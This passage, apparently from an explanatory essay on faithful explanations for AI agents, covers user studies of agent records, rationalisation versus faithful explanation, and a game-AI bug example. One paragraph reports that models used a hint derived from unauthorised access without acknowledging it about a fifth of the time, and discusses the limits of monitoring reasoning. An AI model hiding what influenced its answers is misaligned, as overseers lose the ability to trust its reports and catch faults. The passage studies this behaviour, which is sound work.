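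The second study compared three ways to summarise the record. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between formats, so the ranking is uncertain. But people who accepted wrong answers often said the process looked reasonable, and a flowchart makes the process look reasonable even when one step went wrong.

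The third study tested a new design based on the list. People found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. All this suggests that a detailed record can itself work as a plausible explanation. The participants in the first two studies worked at a large technology company and were familiar with such agents, so ordinary users might well do worse.

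### Who needs a faithful explanation?

Ehsan and colleagues argue that approximate explanations can be enough for lay users. People don't have full access to their own reasons either, but others still learn from their explanations. A rationalisation is quick and easy to understand, while a list of Q-values would be faithful but useless to most people. They accept that some situations call for a deeper and more accurate explanation.

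An explanation needs to match what the agent actually did when engineers use it to investigate a fault. Xiong and colleagues describe computer-controlled fighters in an online game that attacked twice before using a special skill, although expert players use it right after the first attack. An analysis of the features behind the second attack showed that the software had marked the skill as unavailable. Engineers traced this to a bug that stopped the game from registering, after an attack, that the fighter was standing on the ground. A rationalisation learned from human players might have given a tactical reason for the second attack, and the bug could have gone unnoticed.

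Young warns that monitoring a model's reasoning for safety gives "a false sense of security" if the model leaves out what influenced it, but also cites Baker and colleagues' argument that imperfect reasoning can still be useful for monitoring, as long as it tends to reveal dangerous behaviour. The hint tests give both views some support. Models acknowledged the hint that gave an answer obtained through unauthorised access more often than any other hint, but about a fifth of the time they used it without acknowledging it. An investigator can therefore learn a lot from an admission but shouldn't treat silence as evidence that nothing was wrong.

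Lay users don't need every detail, but they do need a real reason. If a robot in a hospital stops because of a problem with its map, "I stopped because of a problem with my map" is as short as "I stopped to let you pass", and a nurse who hears it knows to call someone.
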